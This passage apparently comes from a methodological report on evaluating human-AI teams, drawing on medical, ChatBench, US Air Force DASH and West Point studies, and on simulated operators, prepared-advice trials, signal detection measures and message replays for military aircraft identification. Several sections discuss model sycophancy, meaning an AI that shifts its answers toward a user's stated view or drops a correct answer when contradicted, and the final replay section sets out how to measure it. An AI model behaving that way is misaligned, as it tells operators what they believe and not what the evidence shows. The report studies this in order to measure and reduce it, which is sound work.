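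The model-alone arm also favored the models by giving them a complete case description written by doctors. The researchers added this arm after preregistering the human experiment, to help understand the results. A participant who pasted the whole scenario into the chat would presumably have received equally good answers. The 94.9% is best read as the models' performance with full information, which few real users provide.

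Bean and colleagues cite similar results for professionals, although trained officers may do better than members of the public paid £2.25 to play a patient. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and doctors diagnosed only marginally better with a language model than without one. In both cases the AI alone did best. The three models in the medical trial date from 2024, and today's models would probably score higher when tested alone, but people would not necessarily benefit more from using them.

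### Incomplete messages or rejected advice

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) applied the same three arms to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Paid participants answered some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times without a user.

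To find out how conversation introduces errors, the researchers selected questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts, then examined the more than 300 cases where a participant using GPT-4o still got the answer wrong. The model had given the participant the right answer in 36% of these cases, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%.

Participants received the right answer in only 36% of these failures, so rejection of good advice, including any algorithm aversion, can explain at most that share. It probably explains less, since some participants may have misread the answer or stopped paying attention. The model and its settings were the same as in the solo attempts, so the main difference in the other 64% was the text the model received. In 69% of the failures, the participant's first real message did not closely rephrase the original question. Often the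 participant had asked something related but different, or had left out information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

This is good evidence that the messages mattered more than rejected advice, but it has gaps. Chang and colleagues do not report how often participants reworded the question when they ended up with the right answer. If they reworded it 69% of the time in those cases too, the wording would explain little. A few of the wrong answers may also have been bad luck, since a model that fails one time in 20 would still have a perfect record in 50 attempts about 8% of the time. Another instance of GPT-4o classified the conversations, and it may have made mistakes. An evaluator could test the explanation directly by replaying the recorded messages with the missing details restored.

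Even when a participant's message contributes to a failure, the model's behavior may also contribute. A good assistant asks for a necessary number when a question lacks it, and the 43% of failures without a clear answer may include many in which GPT-4o did not ask. Participants can also add their own opinions when they reword a question. Writing "I think it's B, right?" could trigger sycophancy, but a count of reworded questions would not distinguish this from a forgotten number.

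In the medical trial, at least 31 of every 100 conversations with GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition that did not reach the participant's final answer. Roughly 66 of every 100 conversations ended in failure, so the model had offered something correct in about half of the failures or more, compared with 36% in *ChatBench*. The difference makes sense, because a mathematics problem has one answer, while the medical participants had to choose from a mixed list of suggestions. An evaluator should therefore not apply either percentage to aircraft identification. More failures may arise after the model's answer if it proposes several identities for a track, or before it if officers have to describe the track in their own words.

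Conversation with the model also helped participants. In *ChatBench*, one group answered each question alone before using the model. With the model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Some participants correctly answered questions that the model, working alone, got wrong in more than nine of ten attempts. In nearly half of those cases, the model had given the right answer in response to the participant's messages.

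The two solo arms are a poor substitute for the team arm. A statistical model that used both the participants' and the AI's solo accuracy to predict the team's accuracy on each question achieved a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63. Differences in solo accuracy would also have misled a buyer choosing between the two AI models. GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points alone, but by only 9 points when people used them directly and by 5 when people tried the question first.

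The format of the solo test also affected the comparison. When Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the models' solo scores differed from the team's by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. An evaluator who used the letter-only format would have blamed the participants for a gap partly caused by the answer format.

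### The Air Force's 97% and 48%

The best-known military figures of this kind come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In the third, in September 2025, six teams from industry and one from the Air Force worked with American, Canadian and British operators on tools that generate courses of action, such as a plan to route a bomber and arrange its refueling and escorts.

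In Nellis Air Force Base's press release on the results, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), Col. John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, says the "best in machine-class solutions" achieved 97% viability and tactical validity. Human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and valid.

The wording suggests that the Air Force compared its best machine results with typical human ones. If "best in machine-class" means the best of the seven teams' tools, luck would inflate the figure. Suppose each tool has an 80% chance of producing a valid plan for any given problem and is tested on 20 problems. The best of the seven would score about 91% on average, even though each tool's true rate is 80%. A fair comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew.

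However, luck is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. If all seven tools were only as good as the human planners, the best would score in the low 60s under the same assumptions. At least one tool was probably better than the crews at producing acceptable plans under the experiment's conditions.

Those conditions are the harder problem, because the release omits most of the details needed to judge them. It does not give the number of crews or problems, or describe the planners' experience or usual software. Nor does it identify who judged the plans or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand, and readers cannot tell whether the crews and the tools had to plan around the same ones. Even the speed figures are hard to reconcile. A plan that arrives "up to 90% faster" than one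 taking 19 minutes would take nearly two minutes, but the release also reports machine plans in under one minute.

The preceding experiment, DASH 2, suggests how much such results can vary. It took place in August 2025 and concerned the choice of weapons for a target. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. But MilitarySpot, a military news site, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It adds that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the validity of recommendations from 70% to over 90%. MeriTalk reports that the teams watched operations without machine assistance before they designed and tested their tools. If the final problems resembled the ones they had watched, the tools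 had an advantage that they might not have in a new kind of fight.

For an evaluator of human-machine teams, the main omission from the DVIDS release is a validity figure for plans that operators made with a tool's help. Operators did work with the tools in DASH 3. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point for her own planning. The 97% and 48% figures are consistent with operators correcting the tools' remaining errors, spoiling good plans by editing them, or approving whatever appeared on the screen.

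In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, the Air Force research psychologist Elizabeth Frost predicted that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". For a team to do so on the published measure, operators would have to improve on the model's plans, which were already 97% valid. Perhaps they could, especially on problems unlike those in the experiment, but the figures for the model alone and operators alone do not show this. In the medical trial, participants who used models were worse at naming conditions than either the models alone or the people without them.

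Later accounts tend to omit the qualification that the 97% applied to the best machines. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) attributes it to AI systems in general. Accounts of later experiments have focused on other measures. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a battle management experiment, and ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on operators' workload. Determining whether teams make better plans than crews or machines alone would require judges to assess the validity of plans from all three on the same problems, without knowing where each plan came from.

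### Simulated operators as a fourth arm

Crews are scarce and expensive, so a trial might add an arm in which a second language model plays the operator. This simulated operator can hold thousands of conversations overnight and, unlike an officer, can repeat a scenario without remembering the last attempt. Whether it behaves enough like an officer has to be tested, and most of the evidence so far comes from customer service.

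In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as returns and exchanges from a customer played by a language model. They had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of its retail tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent. They then judged who had caused the failure in 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, matched for difficulty.

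| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The most common cause of failure was the agent in simulation but the customer in trials with real people. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to separate a model's contribution from its operators'. A service that relied on simulated crews might pay to retrain a model when its officers' messages were the larger problem. The samples are small, and the difference in the agent's share of failures could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 44 percentage points. The researchers also judged the causes themselves. Still, the result is consistent with *ChatBench* and the medical trial, where real people often left out information the model needed.

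The simulated customers also gave a distorted picture of which tasks were hard. On tasks that the agent completed in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded with only 39.0% of the American participants. On tasks that it never completed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of them. The second discrepancy is weaker evidence than the first, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated attempts each. If the agent can complete a task one time in five, it will still fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

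The simulation's average error in predicting success was also higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7). A coalition exercise might face a similar problem if its simulated officers all wrote in one style.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supports much of this with a larger comparison. The researchers had 451 people carry out 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators working with the same agent. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people but with up to 77.8% of the simulated customers, and most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score than the people did. The researchers call this an "easy mode". Simulated customers tended to be polite and give full details at once, and they rarely complained when the agent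 made a mistake. Short messages made up 29.0% of the real customers' turns but only 1.0% of those from GPT-4o.

To make one simulator behave more like people, the researchers told it how people had differed from it, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index, and its predictions of success got worse. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people either.

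The study also found that a simulator can predict how often an agent will succeed almost as well as another group of people would. On tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rates differed by about 8 percentage points between groups of people, and by just under 10 between people and the simulator that matched them best on this measure. But a simulator can do this while writing messages that look very little like people's, so a similar final score is weak evidence that a simulated officer reaches it the way a real one would.

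Training a simulator on real conversations helps in some cases. Chang and colleagues trained one on the chats from 60% of their questions and tested it on the rest. Its correlation with real teams' accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8b. Before this training, the models' own free-text answers predicted the teams' accuracy better than the simulator did, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.61, and running the model alone would have cost less.

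In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in training assistants. In a study with 283 people, an assistant that had practiced with a role-playing model did no better than the untrained original, while one that had practiced with a simulator trained on real users' messages won 58% of its comparisons with the original. But four models built specifically to imitate users or people did not close the gap in the customer service study. Simulators may need training data from the same kind of task, which for military planning would mean first recording many conversations with real officers.

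### Questions that simulation can answer

Simulated operators are most useful for questions about the model that a single example can answer. If a model abandons a correct identification because a simulated officer mildly disagrees, it has that weakness, whether or not real officers would have used the same words. Simulation cannot show how often the weakness will matter in the field. Finding no weakness is also much weaker evidence than finding one, because the simulated officers may never have sent the messages that would expose it.

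Simulators are also suitable for comparing many versions of a model before the service commits any crews. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for these broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The evaluator should report whether the models rank the same with people as with simulators. Using more than one simulator is sensible because Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending only on which model played the customer. A new version's five-point advantage could easily disappear with a different simulated crew.

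Simulated crews are also useful for rehearsing the trial before 40 real crews arrive. They can show whether the software records every message, whether the scoring rule handles strange answers and whether any scenario is impossible. However, researchers still need to check scenario difficulty with people. In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues also ran simulated patients, which named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. On this measure, the simulated patients' scores across scenarios were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

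Simulating officers with a language model cannot measure automation bias or algorithm aversion in a service's real officers. When a simulated officer accepts bad advice, the result describes the language model, and the acceptance rate would change with a different model or differently worded instructions. Simulation has the same limit for feedback loops, because half of the loop is a person changing their mind. An evaluator who wants to measure the operators' contribution has to test real operators, and can at most use simulation to choose which scenarios to give them.

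## Measuring operators with the model's advice controlled

Officers who question a live model do not all receive the same advice. One might ask a neutral question and get a correct identification, while another asks the model to confirm a suspected attacker and gets a wrong one. If the second officer then makes the wrong call, nobody can tell whether the first would have rejected the same answer. Evaluators usually solve this by removing the model from the session and showing the officers advice prepared beforehand.

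### A trial with prepared advice

For each aircraft, the evaluator prepares a right and a wrong identification, each in a confident and a doubtful version. The session then repeats three steps.

1. First answer. The officer examines the track, the flight schedule and the radio log, and records an identification before seeing any advice.
2. Advice. The software picks one of the four prepared versions at random and displays it.
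3. Final answer. With the evidence still on the screen, the officer keeps the first identification or changes it.

Officers learn which answers were right only after the last aircraft, because feedback partway through would change how they treat later advice.

Because the software chooses at random, an officer's skill or way of asking does not affect the advice. If one group of officers follows wrong advice more often than another, the model's dispositions cannot explain the difference, because both groups see wrong advice equally often and in the same words. To measure the operators' contribution, the evaluator can randomly assign some crews to the ordinary procedure and others to a revised one, then compare their final errors.

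Varying the advice's stated confidence independently of its correctness shows how much a confident tone influences an officer. This is hard to measure with a live model. If the model sounds more confident when it is right, an officer who follows its tone and an officer who checks the evidence will often give the same answers.

With prepared advice, the officers do not write their own messages, a step where many errors arose in *ChatBench* and the medical trial. The advice also cannot shift toward an officer's view, as a sycophantic model's would. An evaluator's invented mistakes may be easier to spot than a model's real ones, so it is better to collect wrong answers that the model has actually given.

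### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a design of this kind with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds. The first five were easier, and in the other five the researchers could hide one of the three features completely.

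After giving a first answer, participants saw a recommendation and could confirm or change their identification. The recommendation varied in three ways:

- it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing
- the identification was right or wrong

This makes eight conditions. In the ninth, participants got no recommendation and no chance to revise their answer.

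In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. The public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0%. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues accounted for repeated trials by the same person and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

It is much less clear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest that military training and experience with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Some members of the public may have followed the advice because they could not identify the aircraft themselves.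 The adjustment for practice scores should reduce this problem, but five rounds are a poor measure of skill.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the source was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a better-tested source is reasonable, but the experiment randomized correctness separately, so the better-tested sources did not give better advice. Relying on credentials in this way would also leave cadets vulnerable to a model that overstates its certainty.

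The paper's text gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its tables of descriptive statistics give 14% and 23%. In both pairs, the cadets' rate is a little over half the public's, but neither pair is a reliable estimate of how often officers would change their minds.

The experiment also shows why an evaluator should record operators' decisions and not just ask whether they trust the model. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on an index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that overreliance is a behavior, not an attitude. Trust influences that behavior, and so does the wish to save time.

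### Which trials to count

Kahn and colleagues also report that the predicted probability of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These figures describe the same behavior in the same people as the 3.9% and 9.0% above, but are about twice as high, mostly because the denominator is different.

The lower pair of rates is the number of errors divided by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, so nobody could have followed a wrong recommendation. The higher pair comes from a statistical model that used only trials with wrong advice. If half of the advice was wrong, the cadets had about 258 such trials and the public about 796. Dividing the same 20 and 143 errors by those counts gives 7.8% and 18.0%, very close to the statistical model's predictions.

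A study of automation bias would be better served by a still narrower denominator that counts only the trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer. If the officer's first answer was already wrong in the same way, the advice had nothing to change. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, there were about 199 of these trials, and the cadets followed the advice in 10% of them. None of the three percentages is wrong, but a reader who compared 3.9% from one study with 10% from another would see a difference between crews that may not exist.

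The denominator is a more serious problem for the finding on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups. The 44.4% is 229 of the same 516 trials. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of rounds, which should have produced about 519 easier trials with advice (236 × 5 × 0.44). The 516 therefore seem to be nearly all the easier trials with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet.

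The researchers define following advice as switching to match it. A cadet who answered "friendly", saw a correct recommendation of "friendly" and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. This seems to have happened often. About 258 trials had correct advice, and if 23% of first answers were wrong, the advice contradicted the cadet in only about 59 of them, too few to account for the 229 rejections counted.

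This method of counting would produce a rate near 45% in any group that received correct advice half the time and rarely changed its answers, so the observed rate is weak evidence that cadets distrust algorithms, and the similarity between the two groups means little. The true rate could be high or low. Calculating it would require the number of trials in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer.

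### Advice nobody can check, and warnings that never come

Kahn and colleagues rightly left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because one of the identifying features was hidden, so participants could not verify the recommendation. Deferring to advice is automation bias only when evidence against the advice is available. An officer who cannot see an aircraft's tail and defers to a well-tested system has made a sensible choice, even if the system turns out to be wrong.

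A military trial can easily mistake a hard case for automation bias, because its hardest scenarios tend to be the most realistic. If the radar track is ambiguous, the flight schedule is out of date and the model labels the aircraft "hostile", a wrong final answer shows that the team failed, but it doesn't show automation bias. Before the trial, the evaluator should give each case to experienced officers who have plenty of time and no advice from the model. If they cannot reach the right answer from the evidence on the screen, the evaluator should not count operators' errors on that case as automation bias.

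The West Point experiment also could not record errors of omission, because participants could revise their answers only after a recommendation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes these errors, in which people fail to act because a machine did not alert them, from errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's incorrect directions.

To observe omissions, the evaluator has to include trials in which the system gives no warning when it should. For example, officers might monitor 20 tracks with a model that flags suspicious ones, and in some trials the software would withhold the flag from an aircraft that is clearly turning to attack. The evaluator would then compare how often these officers miss the aircraft with how often officers monitoring the same tracks without a model miss it. Comparing them only with officers who received the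 flag would show that the warning helps, but not whether relying on it made officers less watchful.

Asking officers for a first answer may also reduce the automation bias it is supposed to measure, because it forces them to look at the evidence, which an officer who waits for the machine would not do. An evaluator could ask for a first answer in a random half of the trials and show the advice immediately in the other half. If officers make more errors after wrong advice when they see it immediately, then answering first reduces the bias, and the service might consider requiring it in the field.

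### Discrimination and readiness to accept

The rate of following wrong advice is a poor measure on its own, because an operator who ignores every recommendation will never follow a wrong one. Signal detection theory combines it with the rate of following right advice.

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the officer an impression of how credible it is. Right advice seems more credible on average, but the impressions overlap, and the officer accepts any advice that exceeds a personal cutoff. Let H be the share of right advice the officer accepts and F the share of wrong advice, counting only trials where the advice contradicts the first answer. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Two numbers then describe the officer:

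- discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations
- the criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], is the position of the cutoff, and a negative value means that the officer accepts advice readily

The table applies them to two imaginary officers. For officer A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
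|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Officer B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

Officer A follows wrong advice twice as often as officer B, mainly because A accepts advice more readily. The two are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong.

Which officer does better depends on the model. If the model is right in 80% of the cases where it contradicts the officers, officer A ends up right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of those cases and officer B in 70%. If the model is right in only 30% of them, officer A ends up right in 55% and officer B still in 70%. With the weaker model, officer A needs a reason to accept its advice less often, such as the model's record on similar aircraft or a rule that requires a check. Accepting advice less often, at the best cutoff for that model, would bring both officers to about 75%, a gain of 20 points for officer A but only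 5 for officer B. With the stronger model, accepting advice less often would make both officers worse.

Changing the cutoff does not help either officer distinguish good advice from bad. To do that, they need better information, such as the raw sensor data next to the recommendation, or practice with the model's typical mistakes. The model's stated confidence can also help if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence separates its right and wrong answers more clearly. When the evaluator randomizes confidence independently of correctness, it cannot help officers in this way, and d′ reflects only what they can work out from the evidence. Measuring the value of informative confidence requires a second set of trials in which confidence is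 linked to correctness.

With few trials per officer, some will accept all of the right advice or none of the wrong advice, which makes z infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of trials, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones.

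*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and the risk of rearrest. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases and gave way in 20%. Putting 34% and 20% into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were not very good at choosing which advice to accept, and a criterion of about 0.63, which means they were reluctant to accept advice.

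This reluctance lowered people's accuracy. Out of every 100 cases, the AI contradicted them in about 34, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People ended up right in 0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13 ≈ 17.5 of these 34 cases, but would have been right in 21 if they had always followed the AI. These averages cover very different tasks and should not replace a measurement of military crews. They do suggest that a trial designed only to catch officers who trust the AI too much could miss a larger loss from officers who trust it too little.

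### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

Officers cannot reliably accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones without already knowing the answers, so this should not be the standard for appropriate reliance. An officer who follows advice that is right 99 times in 100 has not shown poor judgment the one time it is wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own first answer. They compare people with a fairer standard, a rational decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and knows how often each is right in cases like it. This comparison separates reliance loss, which comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which comes from accepting it in the wrong cases.

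Suppose the model contradicts the officers on 100 aircraft. For 50 of these, the sensor data are complete and the model is right 90% of the time. For the other 50, the data are fragmentary and the model is right 30% of the time. There are only two possible identifications, so when the model is wrong, the officer is right. The table shows what the officers do, assuming that within each group they accept right and wrong advice equally often.

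| Sensor data | Model right | Officers accept the model's answer | Officers' final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (50 aircraft) | 45 | 40 | 37 |
| Fragmentary (50 aircraft) | 15 | 30 | 23 |

The officers got 60 right, the same number they would have got by always accepting the model's answer. A rational decision-maker would accept all of the model's answers when the data were complete and none when they were fragmentary, and would get 45 + 35 = 80 right. This decision-maker would accept 50 answers. The officers accepted 70, so they relied on the model too much.

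Helping the officers choose which answers to accept would be more useful than reducing their reliance. A person who had to accept 70 answers and chose them as well as possible would take all 50 with complete data and 20 of the others, and would get 72 aircraft right. The officers got 80 − 72 = 8 fewer aircraft right because they accepted too many answers, and 72 − 60 = 12 fewer because they accepted the wrong ones. A display that clearly marked fragmentary data could recover much of the second loss, but a general warning to be skeptical might only make the officers reject more good answers.

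The calculation depends on how accurately the evaluator describes what the officers could see. If the officers ignored a clue that the evaluator never recorded, the rational standard would be too low and the discrimination loss would look smaller than it was. The evaluator also needs enough cases of each kind to estimate how often the model and the officers are right.

### Why a sensible operator might not check

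The rational decision-maker in this comparison examines the evidence at no cost. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, add the effort of solving a case independently. In their model, a person who wants the best return accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one).

Suppose an officer who checks is right 80% of the time, and the effort of checking is worth a tenth of the combined reward for a right answer and penalty for a wrong one. The officer will then accept any advice that is at least 70% likely to be right. If the model is right 75% of the time, the officer will accept its advice without checking, and the service will lose accuracy. A faster way to check could help this officer a lot, but training on AI errors would do little because the officer already knows how reliable the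 model is.

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea by paying 180 people to classify distorted images with an AI's help. Participants saw the AI's answer immediately and chose whether to accept it or classify the image themselves. One group earned a fixed reward for each correct answer. Another earned a smaller reward plus a bonus for any image they classified correctly themselves. For a third group, the bonus applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

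The first group accepted the AI's answer without attempting the image 50.5% of the time. The rate fell to 13.0% with the general bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. However, much of this apparent independence was false, because participants with the general bonus often chose to classify the image themselves and then submitted the AI's answer anyway. Several admitted doing this for the money. Both bonuses also made people accept less advice on images where the AI was better than they were.

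Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The researchers report these differences as statistically significant, but differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation are normally far too small to detect with 60 people in each group. The fall in reliance is much larger and more convincing. A service that rewarded officers for overriding the model would probably get more overrides, but they might not be good ones.

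The West Point cadets received a little course credit for finishing the survey, however well they did. Real officers have much more at stake, which should make them check the model's advice more, but they may also have 20 other aircraft to watch. The trial should therefore reproduce the mission's workload, which could plausibly increase or decrease reliance.

### Past errors, expertise and doctrine

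Operators also respond to the errors they have seen. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed to draw the right diagram in 10%, 30% or 50% of demonstrations. They then asked how much each person would pay to use it for a chance at a $0.50 reward. The average bid was $0.27 at the 10% error rate, $0.24 at 30% and $0.21 at 50%. The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was small and could have been chance.

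Participants also responded rather weakly to the error rate itself. For someone who took the demonstrations at face value and did not mind risk, raising the error rate from 10% to 50% would lower the tool's value by 20 cents, from $0.45 to $0.25, but bids fell by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

In a trial with prepared advice, the evaluator controls this history and should give every crew the same one. The overall error rate matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If half of the prepared advice is wrong, officers may become more suspicious than they would be with a fielded model that is wrong one time in 20, so a low rate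 of automation bias in the trial would be weak evidence of a low rate in the field.

The evidence on whether expertise reduces automation bias is mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their normal work. Expertise may explain the difference, but the studies differed in many other ways, and Ziadeh and Knoche also consider weak incentives a possible cause of the bias.

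*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in teams with two AI systems each. The teams recorded a first answer before they saw the AIs' suggestions. They gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%. But when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while a right answer was available, they failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. The AIs were live, so the researchers did not randomize this agreement, and some of those questions may have been misleading. A trial with prepared advice could test whether the agreement caused these failures by randomly giving officers a second recommendation that agrees with their first answer.

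The quiz players accepted right advice far more readily than the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets. One likely reason is that in about half the cases they had no answer of their own, or had one they weren't confident in, so they gave up little by accepting the AI's. Willingness to take advice seems to depend heavily on the task, so an evaluator should not use a rate from another field to predict how officers will behave.

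When people are poor at judging advice, the service can change the procedure so that they do not have to judge it. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI answer independently. If the two disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice directly, and the least skilled third of decision-makers gained most. But Berger and colleagues calculated this result by recombining existing decisions, so no one has shown that real teams would behave the same way. The procedure also needs the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which may be too many for a crew under attack.

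Operators' habits reflect the organization that trained them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the operation of the US Army's Patriot missile system as biased toward the system, and that of the Navy's AEGIS combat system as biased toward the human. Neither bias is always safer. In the Vincennes case, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, AEGIS correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. If the Army and the Navy intend to use the same model, the evaluator should test crews from both and report each service's discrimination and readiness to accept advice separately, because an average might not describe the crews of either service.

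## Measuring the model with the operator's input controlled

A replay tests the model without operators taking part, the reverse of a test that gives operators prepared advice. The evaluator collects messages that officers have already sent, changes one feature of them, and runs the model on every version. No officer acts on the answers, so automation bias and algorithm aversion cannot affect the result.

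### How to run a replay

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect. Take messages from recorded sessions, along with everything else the model had received by that point, such as the track data, the earlier exchanges and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer or service gives the model).
2. Edit. Write versions of each message that differ only in the operator's view.
3. Run. Put each version to the model many times, because a language model can answer the same message differently on each run.
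4. Compare. Calculate the error rate for each case under each version, then average the differences over all the cases.

One message might produce these versions:

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| As sent | "Track 12 is off the airway and not answering the radio. I think it's hostile. What do you make of it?" |
| View removed | "Track 12 is off the airway and not answering the radio. What do you make of it?" |
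| View reversed | "Track 12 is off the airway and not answering the radio. I think it's an airliner. What do you make of it?" |
| Third party | "Track 12 is off the airway and not answering the radio. The other watch officer thinks it's hostile. What do you make of it?" |

All four versions keep the facts about the airway and the radio, because any good adviser would use them. Some messages are harder to edit. "It's coming at us like an attacker" combines the operator's opinion with a description of the flight path, so deleting the whole sentence also removes evidence. A second person should therefore check that each pair of versions contains the same facts. The form of the sentence should also stay the same where possible. For example, "Confirm that this is an attacker" becomes "Confirm that this is an airliner" when reversed. Turning it into an open question would change both its form and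 the view it expresses.

An evaluator can also replay a later point in a conversation. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays a transcript through the model's first answer, adds one line, and asks for the answer again. The line has nine versions, including contrary opinions at three levels of confidence and two insults. A tenth condition omits the line as a control, since a model may change its answer simply because someone asked twice. If a model changed 6% of its answers with no added line and 20% after a contrary opinion, the opinion would account for only 14 of the 20 percentage points.

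### Splitting the effect of a stated view

Suppose the evaluator replays messages about 200 aircraft on which the operator was wrong. The model errs on 10% of the neutral versions, 18% of the versions that attribute the wrong view to another officer, and 28% of those that attribute it to the operator. The operator's view therefore adds 18 percentage points to the error rate. Deference to any stated view accounts for 8 of those points, and the other 10 arise because the view is the operator's.

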